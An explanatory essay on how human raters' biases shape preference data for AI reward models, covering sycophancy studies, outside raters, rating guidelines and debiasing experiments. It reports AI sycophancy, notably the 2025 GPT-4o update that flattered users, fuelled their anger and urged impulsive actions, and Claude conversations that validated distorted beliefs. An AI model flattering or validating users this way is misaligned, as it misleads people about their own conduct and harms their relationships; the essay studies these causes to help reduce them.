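*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, a comparison of existing datasets in which an AI judge graded how far each answer validated the user's claims. The share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more validating answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less validating one by 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, a public website whose visitors vote on answers to their own questions. The margin was 10.6 points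 in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset whose paid raters chose answers as if they had written the requests, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture the values of people in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three.

These overall figures don't support the conjecture, since Chatbot Arena's real users favoured agreement slightly less than HH-RLHF's paid raters did. But for claims about morals or relationships that the judge considered invalid, which most closely match the quarrel, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. From low-stakes to high-stakes conversations, the margin rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. People defending their own conduct may well behave this way. However, the datasets also differ in their topics, the answers on offer and the tasks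 given to raters, so the contrast can't be attributed to who wrote the prompt.

The same study points to another way for a reward model to learn agreement. When a user's factual claim was valid, preferred answers were rightly more validating, by about 14 points in both Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. If users are right more often than wrong, the better answer usually agrees with them, and a reward model can learn to favour agreement in general from raters who made no mistakes. Independent raters wouldn't prevent this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest checking how valid the users' claims are and reweighting the data so that cases where the user needs correcting have enough influence.

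### What outside raters miss

A drawback of using outside raters is that the user knows things the transcript leaves out. Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, asked people to chat with a language model and say how much they liked the conversation. Three outsiders then rated a sample of the chats as if they had been the user. The correlation between the users' ratings and the outsiders' average was 0.35 for 46 conversations about factual topics and 0.14 for 50 conversations about emotional experiences. The second figure is too low to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. One user, who was excited about moving house, gave the conversation 1 out of 5, while the outsiders' average was 3.67. The outsiders also disagreed a good deal among themselves, so a larger panel might have matched the users somewhat better.

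Feelings are especially hard to read from outside. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labelled the emotions in their own posts. Six other people labelled each post. Agreement between the writers' labels and the outsiders' majority ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. AI models did better than the human outsiders on most emotions, though still not well. Human raters who shared the writer's age group, gender and race did slightly better. A developer who picks raters resembling the user may therefore get a better reading of the user's feelings, but similar people are also more likely to share the user's mistakes, as in the table's third row.

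Outsiders may also not know what the user needed. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests AI agents that operate a computer for a user, played by another AI model with a full description of what that user wants. Two human raters, who saw the conversation and the result but not the original task, agreed more with an outside AI judge than with the simulated user, but the simulated user's ratings were better at separating successes from failures. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) reports a similar problem with real users of a personalised research tool. Four AI judges had the same context as the users, along with examples, but predicted satisfaction no better than always guessing the most common outcome.

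How much this matters depends on the quality the developer wants to measure. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, had outsiders rate 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. With about five raters per conversation, reliability was 0.69 for both the accuracy of the recommendations and satisfaction, but only 0.47 for rapport and 0.41 for how human the recommender seemed. Scores for many qualities also moved together, as if raters had formed one overall impression and used it to answer most of the questions. The reliability figures measure agreement among the outsiders, so they don't show whether the people in the conversations would have agreed with them.

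The user can judge better than an outsider whether an answer about the quarrel was clear and addressed their worry, but they have a stake in whether they wronged the colleague. A single rating combines these judgments, so having an outsider give it makes the judgment of wrongdoing fairer and the judgments of clarity and relevance less informed.

### Why outside raters may still reward support

The worked example assumes that outsiders favour agreement only when they hold the user's view. Shapira and colleagues mention that a rater may also prefer an answer because it is kind or saves the user's face, even while thinking that the user is wrong. The preference for agreement is then a shared bias, and balancing the camps won't remove it.

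Shapira and colleagues cite an early sign of this from Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found sycophancy in five AI assistants and looked for its source in preference data. Answers that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to win comparisons, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. Both people and reward models also often preferred a well-written sycophantic answer. The assistants are long out of date, but the finding about people has held up better, although the more recent dataset comparison suggests that the preference is small on average and varies widely with the kind of claim.

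Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. One used live chats about real conflicts, and in the other two, people imagined themselves in somebody else's dilemma. For these two, the researchers adapted four dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly, choosing cases in which the forum had decided against the person asking. Each participant in these two read one reply, which either affirmed that person's conduct or disagreed with it, and then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table gives the estimated effect of the affirming reply or chatbot, in points.

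| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

People with no real stake in the dilemma still rated the affirming reply higher. The effect on rated quality was larger in the imagined dilemmas than in the real conflicts, though a single written reply and an eight-turn chat are too different for a close comparison. The researchers had also asked these participants to imagine being the person in the wrong, so they weren't fully independent judges. The result is most relevant to projects such as HH-RLHF that ask paid raters to choose as if they had written the prompt. It doesn't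 show how someone would rate the same replies after hearing from both sides.

Participants rated the affirming replies roughly 9 to 15% higher in quality, a modest advantage compared with the replies' effects on their judgment. In the live chats, people who had talked to the affirming chatbot became about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disagreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. A reward model trained on the quality ratings would score the affirming chatbot higher and would have no information about the lower rate of apologies.

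Participants often described the affirming models as "objective" or "fair", so raters may believe they are rewarding balance. Affirmation raised ratings whether participants thought a person or an AI model had written the reply, although they rated the same reply higher when they thought a person had written it. A warm tone made no significant difference to how right participants felt.

### The GPT-4o update

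OpenAI has described what can happen when training includes feedback from very many users. In April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

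The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give to answers in their own conversations. OpenAI thought this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong, but it acknowledged that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the new signals together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data, and OpenAI suspected that several changes had caused the problem together. The episode therefore fits the conjecture about users who rate their own conversations, but the effect of their ratings cannot be separated from the effects of the other changes.

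OpenAI's checks before the release had a related weakness. The company gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. The results suggested that users liked the model, but a test that measures user approval can't reveal a bias in that approval. Some expert testers at the company had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

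The pattern also appears in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used AI models to examine 1.5 million of them from December 2025 and flag those that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases of each kind of distortion occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the highest rate of any subject. Where the risk was to users' grasp of reality, it most often came from sycophantic validation and most often concerned what another person was thinking or feeling. Users gave flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than conversations in general.

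In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring satisfaction later would help when events correct the user, for instance when a plan that the model praised goes wrong. It would help less with the quarrel, because a user who has heard only that the colleague was to blame may never apologise or learn how the email looked to the rest of the team, and may be just as pleased with the answer a month later.

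## Written guidelines and the standpoint they assign to raters

Written guidelines are meant to change how any rater judges an answer, while hiring outside raters changes who judges it. The guidelines range from a single question on a rating screen to the 182-page manual that Google gives the people who rate its search results.

### Four things an instruction can change

An instruction can change the question raters answer, the standard they apply, the standpoint they take or the facts they have. In the quarrel with the colleague, a developer might ask raters which answer is fairer to everyone involved instead of which is better. Or the developer might keep the original question but tell raters to mark down any answer that ignores something the user did wrong. The developer might also tell raters to judge as someone who has to go on working with both people, or show them the colleague's account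 of the presentation.

Published guidelines contain instructions of all these kinds. In *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, Rijo (2026) describes two questions that Google's raters answer about a search result: how well the page achieves its own purpose, and how well it serves the person searching. An excellent page can score badly on the second if it answers a question the searcher didn't ask. Ouyang and colleagues report that OpenAI set a standard for InstructGPT's final evaluations by telling contractors that being truthful and harmless usually matters more than being helpful. In its *General Guidelines* (2025), Google assigns a standpoint by telling raters to represent the people of their own region. It also changes the facts they have by telling them to turn off ad blockers, so that they see the page with its advertisements.

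These instructions correct different faults. Hearing the colleague's side may help a rater who would be fair with better information, but it probably won't help one who always sides with whoever is asking. Being told to consider both people may help the biased rater, but a rater who lacks information still won't know what the colleague would have said.

### Google's search raters

Outside companies employ the people who rate search results for Google, about 16,000 in all. According to Rijo, raters have to study the guidelines and take a test before they start. The edition of the guidelines dated 11 September 2025 was still current in October 2026.

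In that edition, Google tells raters that they must represent people in their "rating locale", the language and place they are assigned, and that they should tell their employer if they don't know the locale well enough. Unless a task specifies otherwise, they should follow the guidelines and their examples, and should not base ratings on their "personal opinions, preferences, religious beliefs, or political views". They should use their best judgment and "represent the cultural standards of your rating locale". Google's *General Guidelines* (2024) used the same wording. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality guidelines update emphasizes users of diverse backgrounds* reports that in December 2019 Google changed the heading from "Raters Must Represent the User" to the present one about people in the locale, and added a paragraph on raters' biases.

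Google asks raters to leave out their own views and apply the standards of the people around them. This replaces thousands of personal leanings with a smaller number of regional ones, so the standpoint isn't fully impartial. A rater who sets aside their own religion may have to apply local standards that come from the same religion. If most people in a region look down on some group of outsiders, a rater who represents the region faithfully may do so too, although Google limits this with separate rules on content that harms particular groups.

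That is a reasonable aim for a search engine, since the results are for people in the region. It's harder to apply to the quarrel, because a rater who represents people like the user will take the user's side, while one who represents the whole office may not.

Google also pools the ratings. Rijo cites 2023 court testimony by Pandu Nayak, then the company's vice president of search, that Google combines ratings of individual results into a score for each query, and then combines those scores into a single measure from 0 to 100 across a sample of queries. No single rating can move a page up or down, but the combined ratings help Google decide whether a proposed change has improved its search engine, and they supply some of the data that its ranking systems learn from. If the guidelines led every rater to make the same error, it would affect both those decisions and that data.

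### How AI laboratories define a good answer

OpenAI gave InstructGPT's contractors a definition of each quality it wanted in an answer. For the final evaluations, a helpful answer followed the user's intention and helped with the task, which included answering the question the user had meant to ask. A truthful answer was accurate and didn't mislead, so it had to reject any false premise in the question. A harmless answer caused no physical, psychological or social harm, treated people with kindness and respect, and contained no bad real-world advice.

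OpenAI also told contractors how to trade these qualities off. They should normally prefer the more truthful and harmless answer. They could prefer a slightly less truthful or harmless answer if it was much more helpful and didn't concern a high-stakes matter such as therapy or medical advice. If two similarly helpful answers were faulty in different ways, contractors should rank the one more likely to harm the user lower, or call it a tie if they couldn't tell.

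Even these instructions don't settle the disagreement. The supportive answer misleads the user by leaving out the missed meetings, which counts against it. The critical answer may hurt the user's feelings, so one contractor might call it psychologically harmful while another might call it good advice. For borderline cases, OpenAI told contractors to ask which answer they would rather receive from an assistant trying to help them with the task. This question puts the rater in the user's place, where self-agreement bias is strongest. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who imagined themselves in someone else's dilemma gave higher ratings to the reply that took their side.

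While contractors were producing the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A contractor who followed the instructions correctly both times could therefore have chosen a different answer from the same pair each time.

Anthropic was much less specific when it collected HH-RLHF, the dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness ratings described earlier. It mostly let its raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. This avoids imposing the company's definition, but the reward model then learns from a mixture of standards that nobody has written down.

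Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that developers should choose openly between two approaches. A developer who wants to know what people believe should encourage raters to use their own judgment and keep the disagreements. A developer who wants a model to apply one policy should write that policy into guidelines and have raters follow them. Disagreement then means that raters have misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work. If the developer does neither, the data won't clearly show what raters believe or consistently express one policy.

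### Why an impersonal question did so little

Röttger and colleagues tested how much of the difference comes from the wording of the question and how much from detailed guidelines. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two groups answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" One of these two groups received only a short definition of hate speech, and the other received detailed guidelines.

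The researchers measured agreement within each group using Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when one label is much more common than the other. In the group that gave personal feelings, two raters agreed about a post 73.9% of the time, but the reported figures imply that they would have agreed about 67.4% of the time by chance. Kappa is therefore the 6.5 points of agreement above chance divided by the 32.6 points possible above chance, or 0.20.

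| Question | Further guidance | Agreement between pairs of raters | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria for hate speech | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Criteria for hate speech | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Asking raters about criteria instead of feelings did not improve agreement unless they also had detailed guidelines. This is probably because a short definition doesn't settle hard cases. Someone who reads that hate speech attacks a group still has to use their own judgment to decide whether a bitter joke is an attack. The pattern of disagreement supports this explanation. The posts that divided raters with the short definition did not differ systematically from those that divided raters who gave personal feelings, which is what one would expect if both groups relied on their own views.

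The same could easily happen with the quarrel. If a developer replaced "Which answer do you prefer?" with "Which answer meets the criteria for good advice?", most raters would presumably apply their own idea of good advice. To change the verdicts, the developer would have to say how to judge an answer that is kind but leaves something out.

High agreement does not show that raters applied the guidelines to reach their labels. In *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) had two pairs of people judge whether each of the same 200 sentences from news articles was subjective or objective. One pair assigned the labels directly. They reported relying more on their own criteria as the study went on, and looked at the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. They may have absorbed the guidelines by then, but their labels could not show whether they had.

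The other pair had to say which of 12 guidelines applied to each sentence, and the researchers worked out the labels from their answers. On a scale like kappa's, the pair's agreement on labels was 0.46 in the first half of the sentences and 0.58 in the second, but their agreement on guidelines was only 0.29 and 0.39. They often reached the same label for different reasons. They also needed about two and a half hours per hundred sentences, compared with one hour for the other pair. Four participants are too few for precise estimates, but a developer could use a similar comparison to check whether raters are using the guidelines.

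### Supplying a missing fact

Some shared biases come from missing information. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) studied posts in African American English, a dialect in which some words that sound abusive to outsiders are harmless. Raters who saw only the text often labelled such posts offensive, and models trained on their labels did the same. One model classed 46% of inoffensive posts in this dialect as offensive, compared with 9% of inoffensive posts in English associated with white speakers. Adding more raters who didn't know the dialect would not have reduced this bias.

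The researchers then ran an experiment on 1,351 posts, with five ratings per post in each of three conditions. The first group of raters saw only the post. The second also saw an AI system's estimate of the dialect, and the third also saw the writer's likely race. The second and third groups also read that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them. All raters said whether the post offended them personally and whether it could offend anyone, and the researchers scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. The table gives the average scores for posts in African American English.

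| Information about the writer | Offensive to the rater | Could be offensive to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Dialect | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Likely race | 0.25 | 0.44 |

Information about the writer lowered the score for offence to anyone by 0.11. The effect on personal offence was smaller, and only information about race made a statistically significant difference to it. Sap and colleagues also changed the standpoint by asking raters to consider people from many backgrounds before judging whether a post could offend anyone. Raters who saw only the post scored it 0.22 higher on this question than on the one about themselves. A rater can therefore judge the same post differently from two standpoints, and a wider standpoint can make the verdict harsher even though better information makes it milder. The higher score doesn't make the wider standpoint more accurate, since a post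 that offends one person in a thousand could still be offensive to somebody.

Better understanding may not explain all of the lower scores. About three quarters of the raters were white, and the researchers point out that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The comment that certain words were less toxic was also a strong hint about how to rate them. Since nobody had established how offensive each post really was, the experiment can't show whether the information corrected the bias fully, partly or too much.

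### Asking for facts or asking for a judgment

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that the verdict changes when raters are asked only for facts and the verdict is then worked out by rule. A developer might use this method in the hope of avoiding bias. The researchers wrote four simple codes, covering office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

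Each of the four settings had 2,000 items. For each item, 20 people who didn't know about the code said whether each of the three features was present. If a person reported at least one feature, the researchers counted that as a judgment that the item violated the code. Another 20 people read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then picked the features that justified their answer. Logically, the two methods should give the same results.

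People were less likely to find a violation when asked about one directly. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The people who judged violations were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 features. Telling the people who reported features what the assessment was for, such as whether a meal was healthy and wholesome, did not remove the difference. Whether people gave their verdict before or after listing the features did not matter either.

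Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that raters give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation. Wrongly saying that a dog breaks the building's rules may harm its owner, so it is a more serious mistake than wrongly calling the dog large. On this view, raters asked for facts and raters asked about violations weigh mistakes differently, and neither group is wrong. Models trained on the factual answers also found more violations than people did when judging violations directly. The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from adding 20 to 40% random errors to the training labels.

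Changing the question mattered here, although it had barely improved agreement about hate speech in the earlier experiment. Balagopalan and colleagues explain that, by their definition, all the groups in that experiment were answering factual questions, because none had to judge directly whether a post broke a rule. The two experiments also measured different things. If a new question makes every rater equally more lenient, the average verdict changes but agreement may stay much the same, so a developer who watches only agreement could miss the change.

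For the quarrel, a developer could use a checklist and mark down any answer that omits the missed meetings or the colleague's humiliation. Or the developer could ask whether the answer misleads the user about their share of the blame. More answers would probably fail the checklist, including some that most people would excuse.

### Rubrics and overall preferences

A rubric extends the checklist by assigning points to each of many criteria and adding them up. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubrics with simple preferences in legal work, where experts often recognise quality more easily than they can define it. They recruited 51 practising lawyers and used 30 tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. Legal experts had already written a rubric for each task. The researchers had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, produce answers at three levels of quality by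 telling it to be excellent, good or intermediate in depth, precision and four other respects.

The lawyers alternated between scoring the three answers to a task by the rubric and choosing the better answer in each pair. The researchers then checked how well each method recovered the intended order.

| Measure | Rubric | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the intended order, pooled across lawyers | 0.150 | 0.908 |
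| Individual comparisons that favour the intended answer | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The difference is much larger in the pooled results because averaging removes noise. Averaging helped the rubric scores less because, on about three quarters of the individual criteria, answers of different quality received the same score.

The better answers were usually longer, and people tend to prefer longer answers anyway, so the researchers collected 300 further comparisons in which they had reversed which answer was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the preference method's advantage over chance is associated with length. If that share holds for the whole dataset, the remaining advantage would correspond to a success rate of about 56%, close to the rubrics' 54%. This adjustment may be too severe, since a thorough legal answer often has to be long.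 But the lawyers may also have reached the intended order partly because they shared a bias toward longer answers, which happened to favor the better ones.

These results are compatible with the finding that detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement about hate speech. Röttger and colleagues measured whether raters agreed with one another, while Yang and colleagues measured whether raters recovered an order fixed beforehand. Raters can apply a rubric consistently and still miss whatever it omits. Unlike a preference, a rubric can show why an answer won, and Yang and colleagues suggest using rubrics to inform a lawyer's overall choice instead of to calculate a score.

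### The bias that guidelines add

The error model from earlier can include guidelines. It describes a rating as the true quality q plus a shared bias b and an individual error e. Suppose that an instruction removes a fraction c of the shared bias but also adds a bias g of its own, because its authors overlooked something or gave it the wrong weight. The shared bias is then:

(1 − c)b + g

In the earlier example, the critical answer to the quarrel is better by 0.3, but raters share a lean of 0.5 towards the supportive one. Suppose the developer writes guidelines that remove 60% of this lean, leaving 0.2. If the guidelines add no bias, a very large panel will prefer the critical answer by 0.1. But if the developer emphasizes kindness so much that the guidelines add a lean of 0.2 towards the supportive answer, the total lean is 0.4 and the panel will prefer the supportive answer by 0.1.

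| Guidelines | Lean left over, (1 − c)b | Lean added, g | Total lean | Choice of a very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Supportive, by 0.2 |
| Remove 60% and add nothing | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Critical, by 0.1 |
| Remove 60% but overvalue kindness | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Supportive, by 0.1 |
| Remove 60% but overvalue candour | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | Critical, by 0.3 |

The last guidelines give exactly the right result only because their bias happens to cancel what remains of the raters' own. With c at 0.6, guidelines make the ratings less biased than they would be without guidelines only if g is between −0.7 and 0.3. Outside that range, they make the ratings more biased.

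More raters can't remove g, because every rater has read the same guidelines. If eᵢ is the individual error of rater i, the average of n ratings is:

q + (1 − c)b + g + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

Averaging does not reduce g or the raters' own shared bias, and only the last term shrinks as the panel grows. With the earlier values for individual error (σ = 1 and ρ = 0.2), the mean squared error of a very large panel is 0.45 without guidelines, 0.24 with guidelines that add no bias and 0.36 with guidelines that overvalue kindness. The guidelines that overvalue kindness therefore make the scores more accurate on this measure than having no guidelines, even though they lead to the wrong choice.

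In practice, raters follow guidelines to different degrees, so the formula uses the panel averages of c and g. If the guidelines add a lean of 0.2 and half the raters ignore them, the pooled rating has a lean of 0.1 from the guidelines and keeps more of the raters' original bias than if everyone had followed them. Some of the differences between raters will look like noise, but averaging the ratings doesn't remove this lean.

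Guidelines can also turn a factional bias into a shared one. Suppose half the raters think that taking credit for a colleague's work is worse than humiliating someone in public, and half think the reverse. Averaging their ratings may cancel these biases. If the guidelines endorse one view and every rater follows them, agreement will rise sharply and the whole panel will lean in that direction. This is an improvement if the guidelines are right, but kappa would be just as high if they were wrong.

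When a company revises its guidelines, its raters may all change direction together. OpenAI made this kind of change when it reversed its priorities for InstructGPT, as did Google in January 2025, when it began allowing raters to give the lowest grade to pages whose main content came from automated tools and added little of value. Such changes may well be improvements, but the ratings can't show that. Rijo quotes a Google employee, Mimi Underwood, as saying in 2015, "The guidelines reflect what Google thinks search users want." On any point that the guidelines fully settle, 16,000 raters who follow them supply only Google's opinion.

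A bias in published guidelines is at least easier to find than one in raters' habits. Röttger and colleagues argue that writing a standard down lets people examine it and object to it, and Balagopalan and colleagues want developers to disclose the exact questions they put to raters. Detailed guidelines give critics more to examine but also leave more room for bias. An instruction that only asks raters to be fair contains little that could be wrong, so g should be small, but c will also be small if raters can't act on it.

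## Whether asking people to be impartial makes them so

Anyone who asks people to be impartial assumes they can set a bias aside on request. In the formula for guidelines, this means assuming that c, the fraction of a shared bias that an instruction removes, is well above zero. Most of the evidence comes from psychology and economics, where researchers have asked people to be fair about capital punishment, football bets and strangers' wages.

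A developer who wants fairer verdicts on the quarrel with the colleague could tell raters to be fair to both people, warn them that raters tend to side with whoever tells the story, or have them ask themselves whether they would judge the email the same way if the colleague had sent it. The developer could instead choose raters who have no stake in the outcome.

### Death-penalty partisans

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) is the classic comparison of asking people to be impartial with giving them a procedure to follow. It built on an earlier experiment, described in Stafford's *How to overcome bias*, in which people with strong views for or against the death penalty read research on whether it deters murder. Both groups became more convinced of what they already believed, even when the research pointed the other way.

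In the new experiment, the researchers kept the task but varied the instructions. They told some participants to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and to think of themselves as a judge or juror weighing all the evidence fairly. They told others, without mentioning fairness, to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

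Suppose a supporter of the death penalty reads that murders fell after a state introduced it, and finds this persuasive. Under the procedure, the supporter imagines that murders had risen instead. If they would then object that many other things changed in the state during those years, the same objection applies to the actual study.

According to Stafford, asking participants to be impartial made no difference. Each camp still thought the evidence supported its side, as in the earlier experiment. But participants who considered the opposite did not rate the studies they agreed with as better, and their views did not become more extreme.

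A second experiment examined how people test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers also tried materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable without telling people to consider it. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected more bias than the appeal to be impartial did. The experiments had only 150 participants in total, so each instruction can have reached a few dozen people at most. The researchers are also more cautious than Stafford in summarizing the results. They say that considering the opposite worked better, not that the appeal did nothing.

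If participants had just been trying to please the researchers, the appeal to be fair should have worked better, since, as Lord and colleagues point out, it made what the researchers wanted more obvious. Stafford concludes that the participants already wanted to find the truth but lacked a method. If so, telling raters to be fair asks them to do something most of them think they are already doing.

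### Why people who feel objective correct less

To correct a bias deliberately, a rater has to suspect that it exists, know its direction and estimate its size. Suppose the rater then subtracts that estimate, k, from their score. The earlier error formula then becomes:

rating = q + b − k + e

A rater who feels objective sets k at zero and keeps the whole bias. In the earlier example, raters lean by 0.5 towards the supportive answer, which is actually worse by 0.3. A rater who subtracts 0.3 still leans towards the supportive answer by 0.2, but will usually choose the critical one. A rater who subtracts 0.9 leans by 0.4 towards the critical answer, and may mark down a supportive answer when the user has done nothing wrong.

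Many raters probably start with k near zero. In *Bias in bias recognition* (2020), people predicted how they or somebody else would think, feel and act in situations where earlier beliefs or a social stigma might influence them. They expected bias in others but not in themselves. The researchers asked for predictions because asking directly about bias may prompt people to flatter themselves. A rater who reads a warning that "raters tend to side with the user" can therefore believe it about other raters without applying it to themselves.

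Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, review several warnings that failed. In one experiment, people favoured attractive applicants in a hypothetical admissions exercise, and telling them that looks, age, gender identity and race can bias such decisions did not reduce the favouritism. In another, researchers told people that how trustworthy a face looks doesn't predict behaviour and warned them not to use it, but it still influenced the hypothetical prison sentences they chose. Axt and To suggest that people often want to avoid bias but can't tell by introspection what they would have to change. They think a useful warning would have to give the size and direction of the bias.

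People who heed a warning about bias can correct too much. According to *Reactance to Transgressors*, a study of how authorities set penalties, people who notice a possible bias often overcorrect because its size is hard to judge. In a panel of raters, the amount of shared bias that remains depends on the average adjustment. If half the raters ignore a warning and the other half subtract twice the bias, the average no longer contains the shared bias, but the raters disagree more than before.

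Asking people to set something aside sometimes works. Axt and To describe a mock trial in which researchers gave participants unflattering information about the defendant and told them to disregard it as inadmissible. The participants saw the defendant as more aggressive, but they were no more likely to convict than people who had never seen the information. These jurors knew exactly what to leave out and could ask whether the remaining evidence was enough, whereas a rater who sympathises with the user has no single item to leave out. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (2023) also reports success with awareness training for people who had read about a study and then learned that it was invented.

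### What makes a procedure work

The trivia experiments in Axt and To's review tested two kinds of instruction on the same bias, people's tendency to overestimate how many questions they have answered correctly. Telling people to do everything they could to avoid overconfidence had no effect, but asking them to list reasons why their answers might be wrong reduced their overconfidence.

Another procedure makes people choose their criteria before they see the options. In one experiment, undergraduates chose between a man and a woman for police chief, one described as streetwise and the other as well educated. They tended to prefer the man whichever description he had. The preference weakened when they had to decide beforehand which of the two qualities mattered more. Before finding out which answer ignores the user's own mistakes, a rater could likewise decide how serious that fault is.

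Axt and To also describe a contest between 30 ways of reducing the favouritism towards attractive applicants. Practice with immediate feedback worked best, and committing to criteria beforehand was also among the most successful. In a study of the same task, rewarding accuracy with a donation to a charity of the participant's choice made no difference. This fits the idea that participants lacked a method more than motivation. But feedback requires somebody to know the right answer. A developer can supply one for a factual question, whereas feedback on the quarrel would only teach raters the developer's opinion.

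Expecting to justify a decision to others has also reduced bias, although this too seems to be a way of motivating people. In Axt and To's view, having to justify a decision also makes people reason more thoroughly, while money mostly makes them put more effort into the same way of thinking. Other procedures of this kind include choosing rules before knowing one's own position and taking an outsider's perspective. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* recommends taking an outsider's perspective when estimating how long a task will take.

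Later work has extended the original procedure to other biases, sometimes with more modest results. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the inevitable anchoring effect*, applied it to anchoring, the pull of a starting figure on later estimates. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024) tested it on people evaluating a supplier after seeing a high anchor. Those who considered the opposite put the likelihood of using the supplier again at 68%, compared with 74% for those who did not. They also gave the supplier lower scores for cost, but their scores for service barely differed. The effects that did appear were small, about a third of a standard deviation.

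Nobody is sure why considering the opposite works. Axt and To mention that people may split the difference between their first opinion and its opposite, or become less certain and move to the middle of the scale. Either would reduce a bias, but would also weaken a judgment that was already right. If the user in another quarrel had done nothing wrong, a rater who split the difference would still assign them some blame. The opposite also has to be believable, since a related procedure had no effect when participants found the alternative implausible.

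The procedure works only if it reverses whatever causes the bias. Asking raters to imagine that the colleague had sent the email may show that they favor angry senders. It won't show that they favor whoever is telling the story, unless they also imagine the colleague telling it. And if they choose the longer answer because it is longer, swapping the two people won't change their choice.

Most of these experiments used hypothetical decisions and measured only the immediate effect, mainly on participants in Western countries. Raters are paid to work through hundreds of comparisons, and a question that makes them think at first may become a formality within a week.

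### Football fans who knew about the bias

In an American football experiment, neither knowledge of a bias nor a large pool of judges corrected it. Bookmakers set a point spread to handicap the stronger team. If the spread is seven points, a bet on the favourite pays only when the favourite wins by more than seven. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) had fans wager over $20,000 during a professional season against spreads that put the favourites at a disadvantage. The fans bet on favourites more often than on underdogs, even when they knew about the disadvantage.

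Pooling the bets didn't help because the fans' errors went in the same direction, as in Condorcet's theorem when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Experience didn't help either, as the bias grew over the season. Simmons and colleagues think fans may have explained their results in ways that rewarded them for following their intuition. For example, a fan can take a win as proof of good judgment and blame a loss on a dropped pass.

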